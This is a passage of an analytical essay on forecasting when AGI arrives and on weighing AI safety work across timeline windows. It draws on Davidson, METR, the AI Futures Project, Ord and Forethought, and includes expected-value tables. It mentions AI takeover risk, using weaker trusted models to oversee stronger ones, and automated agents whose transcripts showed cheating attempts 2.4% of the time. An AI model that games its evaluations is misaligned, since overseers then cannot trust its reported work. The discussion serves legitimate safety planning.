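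Davidson mostly used one virtual success. To choose f, he looked at how often comparable efforts had succeeded, such as attempts by a serious scientific field to build an ambitious technology. He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. With f = 1/300, 65 years of failure only reduce the next-year chance from 0.33% to 1/365, or 0.27%. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. Someone who gave AGI a very low chance by 2036 because of that failure must have expected, before anyone had tried, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

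If each calendar year counts as a trial, these inputs give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as a trial. Those versions gave 8% and 15%, because both quantities were growing quickly and the same fifteen years would contain many more trials. He then assigned probabilities to the rival rules, with 10% on AGI being impossible, and updated them by how well each had predicted the lack of AGI so far. This is the learning between models described earlier. His central estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

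The obvious objection is that AI research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Projects build on one another, and the chance of success surely changes. Epoch AI's explainer gives an absurd example. If we start counting in ancient times, when people were already trying to automate some of their work, AGI was as likely in any year then as it is today. Davidson replies that nobody has to believe in the trials, because the rule is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, which a reader can judge directly. He also tried versions where researchers must reach several goals in sequence, and got similar figures for 2036. This seems to answer the objection adequately, but it doesn't help with the choice of f, which is subjective and largely determines the result.

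A bigger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI itself. His forecaster goes into isolation in 1956 and each year hears only how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and whether AGI exists yet, so this person has never heard of a language model. In 2021 the exercise was a useful starting point to which one could add the missing evidence. By 2026 there was so much of that evidence that the 8% was of historical interest only. Davidson had moved on to modelling how AI could speed up its own development, and Lifland and colleagues used one of his toy models in their November 2026 forecast.

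### When other evidence outweighs the calendar

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. AGI did not arrive in that time, so under the conditioning rule alone the forecast dates should have moved gradually later. They moved later at first, but then earlier three times in a row.

When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. This was later than the December 2028 given by the group's model at the time, because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. In December 2025 the group published a new model. His median for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, was then early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

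In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably good arguments that by August 2025 AI might complete software tasks that take people 8 hours, with a 50% success rate. Progress turned out to be perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. The missing jump is much better evidence against the fastest scenarios than the absence of AGI is, because those scenarios implied the jump by August, and hardly anyone thought they implied AGI by then.

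The first revision of 2026, in April, brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid 2028 and Lifland's to mid 2030. New AI models had continued the fast trend in METR's tests, which measure how long a software task AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automation even sooner.

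By August the dates had moved only slightly earlier, but the forecasters were more confident in them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) prefers a method that starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of uplift minus one every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Two other methods, based on METR's task lengths and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates.

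The AI Futures Project also decided in August that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and some of the forecasters had disagreed about it without noticing. The August dates are therefore based on a slightly different question from the earlier ones.

#### METR's estimate and the November forecast

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points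 a year afterwards, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In the *AI 2027* scenario, it arrives about five months later.

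In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a 1.7-fold speed-up implies far more help for researchers than that figure suggests. She uses a doubling as a round number. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers' work speeds up only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must speed up ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range is 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

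Lifland and colleagues then forecast in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
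| Extend the growth in uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods that extend a trend are conservative in that they leave out any further acceleration from automation, while staff reports may be too optimistic. Based on these results, the forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development. They also gave AI that beats top experts at virtually everything a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

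The February date is the least trustworthy. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is a legitimate way to learn which models to favor, but here it removed at least 96% of Kokotajlo's August distribution. When a model fits the evidence that badly, the model itself may be wrong, and the surviving runs share its assumptions. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the mismatch and reached no firm conclusion. They found that the date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

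METR's evidence is also weaker than a single number makes it look. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.3. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

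Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt what people were inferring from them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the speed-up, but he thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely one. The difference matters because a speed-up from AI can lead to further speed-ups, while one from buying more chips continues only as long as the company can keep buying them. Mowshowitz also did not go as far as the November forecast. He gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance, but said he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

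So the evidence from one autumn moved a group of forecasters' AGI timelines earlier by a year or more, while the passage of time without AGI would have moved them later. Even after a large discount for the redactions, a research group that only applied the conditioning rule in 2026 would have made its credences worse.

### Mistakes in updating

A forecaster who moves the date back by one year every year is assuming a constant hazard rate, usually without having decided to. With the ten-year deadline above, four uneventful years move the median date back by only two years, while in the running example, three uneventful years move it back by three and a half. Someone who has said "ten years away" for decades should also have shifted weight to slower models as the years passed without AGI. Their expected wait should therefore have grown, unless good news about progress offset the shift.

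A forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving after its median date, so people are also mistaken when they call the forecast refuted because that date has passed without AGI. Even choosing between two rival forecasts can take many years. Suppose we start with equal weight on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which gave a 0.60 probability of AGI arriving after 2029, and on Ord's, which gave 0.85. If there is no AGI by January 2030, the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast falls to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.85) = 41%. If there is still none by January 2037, well after Kokotajlo's median, the weight is about 30%, and neither forecast could be ruled out.

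Checking predictions about the intervening years can settle such disputes sooner. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised this estimate to about 75%. Readers learned much more about the scenario from this comparison than from the lack of AGI in 2025.

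It is easy to count the same evidence twice when combining forecasters. In the comparison just made, conditioning on AGI not arriving by the end of 2029 already lowers the weight on Kokotajlo. An equal mixture of the two forecasts puts 0.33 on the medium window and 0.725 on all years after 2029, so the updated probability of the medium window is 0.33 ÷ 0.725 = 0.455. Updating each forecaster separately and then averaging with the new weights gives the same number. But a group that conditions the mixture and then lowers Kokotajlo's weight again for being too early has counted the same three years without AGI twice.

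Forecasting methods can agree because they share a mistake. Kokotajlo became more confident in August because three methods pointed to the same date. The methods used different data, but the same people chose the inputs and admitted that a wish to confirm their existing views might have influenced them. In November, several of the methods relied on Anthropic's data about itself. A group that has already updated on METR's report shouldn't treat the November forecast as independent evidence.

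#### Today's credence and tomorrow's

A good check on all this is that today's credence must equal the average of the credences we expect to hold later. For any event A and any evidence E that might turn up,

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

This splits the cases in which A happens into those with E and those without. If we update correctly, P(A | E) is the credence we will hold if we see E, and P(A | not E) is the one we will hold if we don't. So the right-hand side is the average of our possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is.

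Our credence that AGI arrives in the short window is 0.35. There is about a 12% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, which would raise this credence to 1. Otherwise it falls to 0.26. The weighted average is 0.117 × 1 + 0.883 × 0.264 = 0.35, which matches our current credence. A year without AGI has to lower the credence a little because AGI's arrival would have raised it a lot.

The same holds for news about AI. If we think there is a 30% chance that next year's results will raise our credence in the short window from 0.35 to 0.60, then it has to fall to an average of 0.24 in the other 70% of cases. If we instead expect it to stay at 0.35 in those cases, our current credence is too low.

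*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes essentially this complaint about the reaction to METR. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their internal progress was fast, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anyone who thought an outside investigation would probably confirm this should have made most of their update before it came out. Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes. A large change doesn't prove carelessness, though, because some people had expected METR to find little. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and for someone with that view the result was a surprise. A careful forecaster can also move three times in the same direction within a year, as the AI Futures Project did in 2026, but one who notices such a run and expects a fourth move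 should make it now.

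## How much a unit of work is worth in each window

Estimating leverage means assuming that AGI arrives in a given window and asking what one more researcher-year would change, regardless of how likely that window is.

### Keeping credence out of the estimate

It is hard to judge what work would be worth if AGI arrived in a given window without being swayed by how likely or frightening that window seems. In the running example, a researcher-year of testing is worth 10 if AGI arrives in 2027–2029. Someone who considers early arrival unlikely may lower that to 3.5. The formula then multiplies by the window's probability of 0.35 a second time, so the short window contributes 1.2 to the value of testing instead of 3.5. The opposite mistake is to raise the 10 to 20 because early AGI is frightening. One way to check the estimate is to imagine that your credence in the window doubled. The leverage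 should stay the same, unless the evidence behind the change also bears on what a world with early AGI would be like.

Leverage should include uncertainty about things other than which window AGI arrives in, including the date within the window. The 10 could come from a 1 in 5 chance that the tests find a danger the developer would have missed, times a value of 50 if they do. The six-year agenda does nothing for arrivals in 2030–2032. If it is worth 14 for arrivals in 2033–2036, and we spread arrivals evenly over the seven years, its leverage in the medium window is 14 × 4/7 = 8. In the long window, if "never" has a third of the probability and the agenda is worth nothing in that case and 9 otherwise, its leverage is 9 × 2/3 = 6.

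### Ord's five factors

The value of an hour's work also depends on how long before AGI someone does it. Ord's 2014 essay gives five reasons.

*Nearsightedness* is the loss of value in early work because we cannot yet see what will be needed. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

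*Course setting* means finding out whether a movement's effort is going in the right direction, and redirecting it if not. An early correction improves all the work that comes after it.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a well-run organisation. People who gain these sooner can use them for longer.

*Growth* is work that increases the amount of labour available later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do better for a while, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But recruiting slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and growing too fast can change the movement's values or make it collapse.

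*Serial depth* is the number of stages that people must complete in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Deep research may be similar, which is a reason to start early. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew of lasted a couple of years at most.

| Factor | Favours | If AGI is 2 years away | If AGI is 20 years away |
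|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later work | Weak, since today's models resemble the ones that will matter | Strong |
| Course setting | Earlier work | Useful only if people can switch within months | Strong |
| Self-improvement | Earlier work | Weak, except for skills people learn quickly | Strong |
| Growth | Earlier work | Weak | Strong, until growth levels off |
| Serial depth | Earlier work | Rules out long projects | Leaves time to start later |

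The last two columns are our own reading. Ord was writing about a longer wait than most people expect now. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 for the leading researchers among them. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later. He also thought work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If he was measuring both against later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth over a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research.

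These guesses weren't based on a model, and they don't apply to shorter waits. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would take between 10 and 24 years to grow tenfold, and in three years it would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 2. An extra hour of recruiting may do better or worse than the average growth rate, but it has just as little time to take effect. Growth can also reverse. Of the $46 billion that donors had committed to effective altruism by 2021, $16.5 billion was from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt the following year.

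Ord allowed for some early research on specific problems because it can show whether a risk is real, make the subject respectable in universities and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. In each case, the research is mainly valuable for helping with direction or growth. A group's work testing models in 2027 could therefore still have some value if AGI arrives in 2040, but that value would come almost entirely from the people it trained and the attention it attracted, not from its results.

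### Forethought's three worlds

Ord's factors are for comparing early and late work on the same problem. In Forethought's January 2026 note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor ask how the problem itself differs between scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045. These dates fall in our short, medium and long windows, although they mark the full automation of AI research, which comes somewhat before AGI. MacAskill and Taylor imagine the three worlds roughly as follows.

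| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, possibly China | Either country, about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Society's experience of AI | Much as in early 2026 | A decade of living with AI at least as good as today's | AI is a long-established part of the economy |

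If AGI arrives in 2027, the safety community will be rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time. If AGI arrives in 2045, the community will have had twenty more years to learn and save, but a crowded field or a shift of the important work to China could leave it with few good ways to spend the money.

Asking what an AGI arrival date implies about the world is much more useful than imagining the same world with a different date. If AGI arrives in 2028, methods close to today's were good enough to build it, so a test of today's models is more relevant than it would otherwise be. Someone who estimates the value of work without making such adjustments will get the short window wrong, even if they assign it the right probability.

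### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways to improve the long-run future. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely. *Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula:

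ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. The subscript b means the default outcome, and x means the outcome if we use our resources as well as possible. Every quantity is conditional on a particular timeline.

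The total value of the future is P × K, so the work adds PₓKₓ − P_bK_b. Adding and subtracting PₓK_b splits this difference into the formula's two terms. The first, (Pₓ − P_b)K_b, is takeover impact, the reduction in risk times the default value of the future. The second, Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b), is trajectory impact, the improvement in the future times the chance that people are around to enjoy it. For work that only improves the trajectory, Pₓ equals the default P_b.

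Suppose that P is 0.60 by default and K is 0.20. Work that raises P to 0.61 is worth 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. Work that raises K to 0.21 is worth 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006, three times as much. Nobody knows whether a point of K is as easy to gain as a point of P, so this doesn't show that trajectory work is three times better. But people who work on takeover need an estimate of K, because the value of raising P depends on it, and most arguments about timelines leave it out.

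#### The estimates of K

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated K by multiplying four probabilities. Each one assumes no AI takeover and success on the rows above it.

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.801 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.955 |
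| Good enough values among those with power | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.195 | 0.137 |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.416 | 0.401 |
| **K, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. In the 2027 world, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such an advantage, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. The total risk of extreme concentration is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.24, which leaves a 0.76 chance of avoiding it. By 2045, she thinks an American coup is much less likely and a Chinese lead much more likely, so the total risk stays roughly the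 same.

Both of them find that the future is worth most if automation comes in 2035. For Taylor, K is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times as high in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good. On MacAskill's figures it has to reduce it by 54% more. If a project would cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world, a rival project aimed at 2027 has to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points. Work aimed at 2045 has to beat work aimed at 2035 by 93% on Taylor's figures and 58% on MacAskill's. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would lower the 93% to about 75%.)

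MacAskill's estimates are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks the bar for good enough moral values may exclude anyone who doesn't start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that we should do as much good as possible for everyone. But the choice between 2027 and 2035 depends only on the ratio, so two people who disagree about K by a factor of four can still give similar advice.

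Nearly all of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the rows about values and reflection. Without them, the 2035 world is only 4% better by Taylor's estimates and 6% better by MacAskill's. Taylor describes her numbers in both rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If Taylor had put 50% instead of 65% on values being good enough in 2035, she would have rated the two worlds equally.

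MacAskill and Taylor warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on short timelines. They first expected long timelines to look best, and changed their minds partly because they had not fully appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes with time. They consider the need to estimate K more important than their numbers for it, and that seems right. A gap of 29% or 54% is also small compared with the differences between projects. In the running example, the agenda is worth 8 in the medium window and 0 in the short one, and no plausible change to K would affect that choice.

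### What this means for different people

The value of takeover work also depends on how much risk people can remove in each world. With more time, a movement can gain money, researchers and knowledge, but governments and other institutions can also notice the problem and leave less risk for the movement to remove. Forethought concludes that takeover work has the highest leverage if automation is about 2 to 10 years away, and that where in that range a person has the most leverage depends on what they have to offer.

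- Researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on the short end. If automation comes soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, so these workers could plausibly beat the 29–54% threshold.
- Funders should look closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, because new organisations and researchers take time to develop. If progress after automation is slow, funders may also be able to hire large numbers of AI workers, which is much easier to scale up than hiring people.
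- People trying to improve the future without a takeover should tentatively focus on long timelines, such as 2045.

The note's advice to direct workers is already slightly out of date. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note came out, but it is one year away for our group in January 2027, so an eighteen-month project would no longer finish in time. The group can still do useful work if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, so the advice holds for our short window as a whole, but less strongly for its first year.

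The advice on trajectory work depends on the chance of avoiding takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor expect to be higher if AGI comes later. By then people will have put more resources into safety and will know more. Progress after automation will probably be slower too, which makes it easier to use weaker, trusted models to keep stronger ones in check. The best counterargument is that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so understands human values well, whereas a later kind of AI might learn mostly by trying to win at something.

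They could not tell whether a unit of trajectory work would improve the future more or less in 2045. Ideas will be better by then, since people have only recently begun to study threats such as AI-enabled coups in depth. But the safety community has unusually close ties to the leading AI companies now, and it would lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took their place. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 0.6 in the 2027 world and 0.8 in the 2045 world, the same improvement is worth a third more in 2045. But if lost influence makes the improvement more than a quarter smaller, the work is worth more in 2027. Losing that much influence over 18 years seems quite possible, so this is the weakest of the three recommendations.

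### When AI can do the research

One of Ord's reasons for waiting was that people might later build tools that make the research easier. By late 2026, AI could do some of the research itself. If an AI agent will be able to do a project for a few dollars in 2029, a researcher who spends 2027 on it may have added very little. That depends on what kind of research AI can do and whether there will be time to use it.

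#### What AI could do in late 2026

AI is best at problems with a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, looked at the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

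The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the price difference is so large that it would be odd to assign a scarce researcher to this sort of problem. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the transcripts, so a person or another system has to check the agents' work.

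In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the broader skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same AI programmer ran everyone's experiments, and each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. They divided the computing time the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' ($282 each against $9,123). For the best models, this ratio had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

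The quality of the final results improved far more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved, although with so few problems this could be chance. They also found no truly new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

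The test leaves out the choice of problem, and here AI looks much weaker. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. With only 92 pairs, the 60% could be off by about 10 points either way. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. (A proposal can differ from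 what people went on to publish and still be good, so this is weaker evidence of poor judgement.)

#### Which work to postpone

These results fit the distinction between empirical and conceptual research in Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026). Empirical research means designing and running experiments once the aim is clear, while conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The third type is the practical work of making particular systems more aligned. He expects AI to take over empirical research first, because conceptual work offers no reliable signal of progress to train on. He concludes that people should give more priority to work that complements automated experiments, such as deciding what those experiments should measure. In the study by Chen and colleagues, humans had already done that part by choosing and checking the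 benchmarks.

The value of early human work also depends on how it combines with AI's work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models. In the additive model, total research is the sum of what humans and AI do. If humans contribute 10 units and AI 90, one more human unit adds 1% to the total. In the multiplicative model, AI does most of the work but humans have to direct and judge it, so total research is human understanding times AI labour. Raising human understanding from 10 to 11 then adds 10% to the total.

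For research with a clear score, the evidence so far favours the additive model. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the human ideas made no noticeable difference. Where nobody can score the result, the multiplicative model is more plausible, because somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. One commenter on the post would rather work on overseeing AI than become an expert on a single problem. Better oversight would let people safely use more powerful AI for research, which would help with everyone's problems.

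#### Whether there will be time

Saving safety work until AI can make it more productive helps only if there is still time to do it. Suppose that AI will eventually make an hour of testing work five times as productive. Saving the hour for then is better than using it now only if the chance of having time to use it is above 1 in 5. If that chance is 1 in 10 when AGI arrives in 2027–2029 and 6 in 10 when it arrives in 2030–2036, the saved hour is worth 0.5 of a present hour in the short window and 3 present hours in the medium one. These chances assume that AGI arrives in the stated window, so they are part of leverage and not credences. The calculation slightly overstates the value of waiting, because only so much work can be done in a few busy months.

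Long projects are harder to postpone because a six-year agenda done five times as fast still takes 14 months. The Metaculus forecast of the lag between weakly general AI and superintelligence is so spread out that the agenda could finish in time or far too late. It would probably finish too late if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI may beat top experts at nearly everything within months of automating AI research.

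AI also speeds up the research that brings AGI closer. Suppose that AGI is two years away at today's pace, and AI then makes both safety research and capabilities research five times as fast. The two years shrink to about five months. Safety researchers do each piece of work in a fifth of the time, but they get no more done before AGI than they would have at the old pace. They get more done only if AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating empirical alignment research takes much the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so there is little reason to expect a larger speedup for empirical alignment research. AI could easily speed up conceptual work less than capabilities research, which makes conceptual work a good candidate for human effort now, even among people who expect AGI soon.

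A group shouldn't follow this too strictly, because forecasts of what AI will automate first could be wrong, and people who never run experiments tend to develop poor concepts. But it does change the running example. If AI can run most safety tests by 2030, tests people ran in 2027 will matter less for an arrival in 2030–2036, because AI can easily repeat them on newer models. A group that expects this should lower the value of testing from 4 to perhaps 2 in the medium window and keep it at 10 in the short window.

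## Comparing strategies by expected value

The research group can now compare strategies by combining its credences for the three arrival windows with its estimates of what work is worth in each:

EV(strategy) = Σ (credence in a window × impact of the strategy if AGI arrives in that window)

### The three programmes

Programme A tests current models, B builds the six-year agenda and C trains people for the field. The considerations about leverage justify adjusting the rough impacts used earlier. A now gets 1 instead of 0 in the long window because, as Forethought points out, direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can move on to other problems. B gets 2 in the short window, since unfinished work may still help a developer, and slightly less than before in the long window, since more of the agenda will be out of date. C gets 4 in the medium window because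 some of the people it trains will be doing useful work by the mid-2030s.

| Programme | Short (0.35) | Medium (0.35) | Long (0.30) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: testing current models | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 + 1.4 + 0.3 = 5.2 |
| B: six-year agenda | 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.7 + 3.15 + 1.5 = 5.35 |
| C: field-building | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 + 1.4 + 3.6 = 5.0 |

B's expected value is the highest, but it is only 7% above C's, and the impacts are guesses that could easily be off by half. If the group expects AI to run most safety tests by 2030 and lowers A's medium-window impact from 4 to 2, A drops to 4.5 and comes last. If B's medium-window impact is 8 instead of 9, B ties with C. The group can reasonably treat the three programmes as about equally good and choose by something it knows more about, such as what its staff do well.

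The programmes are still very different bets, because B is worth at least 2 in every window, while C is worth nothing if AGI arrives before 2030. A reader of Delaney's post suggested making this kind of table for the whole field, with "high", "medium" and "low" in place of numbers, to find work that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. That seems worthwhile even for people who distrust the arithmetic.

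The table also shows how much expected value a group loses by not knowing when AGI will arrive. If the group could learn the right window before choosing A, B or C, its expected value would be 3.5 + 3.15 + 3.6 = 10.25, almost twice that of the best single programme.

### Break-even rules

A and C are equally good in the medium window, so the comparison between them depends only on the other two. Write s, m and l for the credences in the short, medium and long windows. A beats C when

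10s + 4m + 1l > 0s + 4m + 12l

The 4m cancels, which leaves 10s > 11l, or

s > 1.1 × l

A beats C whenever the short credence is more than 1.1 times the long credence, whatever the medium credence is. In the running example, the short credence is 0.35 and the threshold is 1.1 × 0.30 = 0.33, so A wins. But moving one percentage point from the short window to the long one gives C the higher expected value, 5.12 to 5.11.

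The same subtraction works for any pair. A beats B when 8s > 5m + 4l, and B beats C when 2s + 5m > 7l. If the medium and long credences shrink in proportion, A overtakes B once the short credence passes about 0.36. The group can use these rules to see which disagreements matter. For example, two colleagues choosing between A and C need to compare only their views on the 2020s and on the years after 2036, because the medium credence doesn't affect that choice.

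Forethought's thresholds for takeover work need a similar adjustment, because they don't account for how likely each timeline is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should raise Taylor's threshold for work aimed at 2027 from 1.29 to about 2.6.

#### A master's degree

Leverage can reverse a choice that credences alone would support. *Timelines to what?* considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make their work 40% more useful each year from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally valuable, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the value.

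The post then replaces the single date with a distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. Using Greenblatt's figures, it places 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Importance after 2036 counts equally for both options, so we can leave it out. Going straight to work scores 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60, and the degree scores 1.4 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.63.

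Finally, the post gives work three times as much leverage if the crucial period comes before 2029, and a third as much if it comes after 2036. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With these weights, going straight to work scores 0.87 and the degree about 0.61.

The evidence for the multipliers of 3 and 1/3 is weak, since they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the period before 2029 is enough to make the degree the worse choice.

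### Why a less likely window can deserve more work

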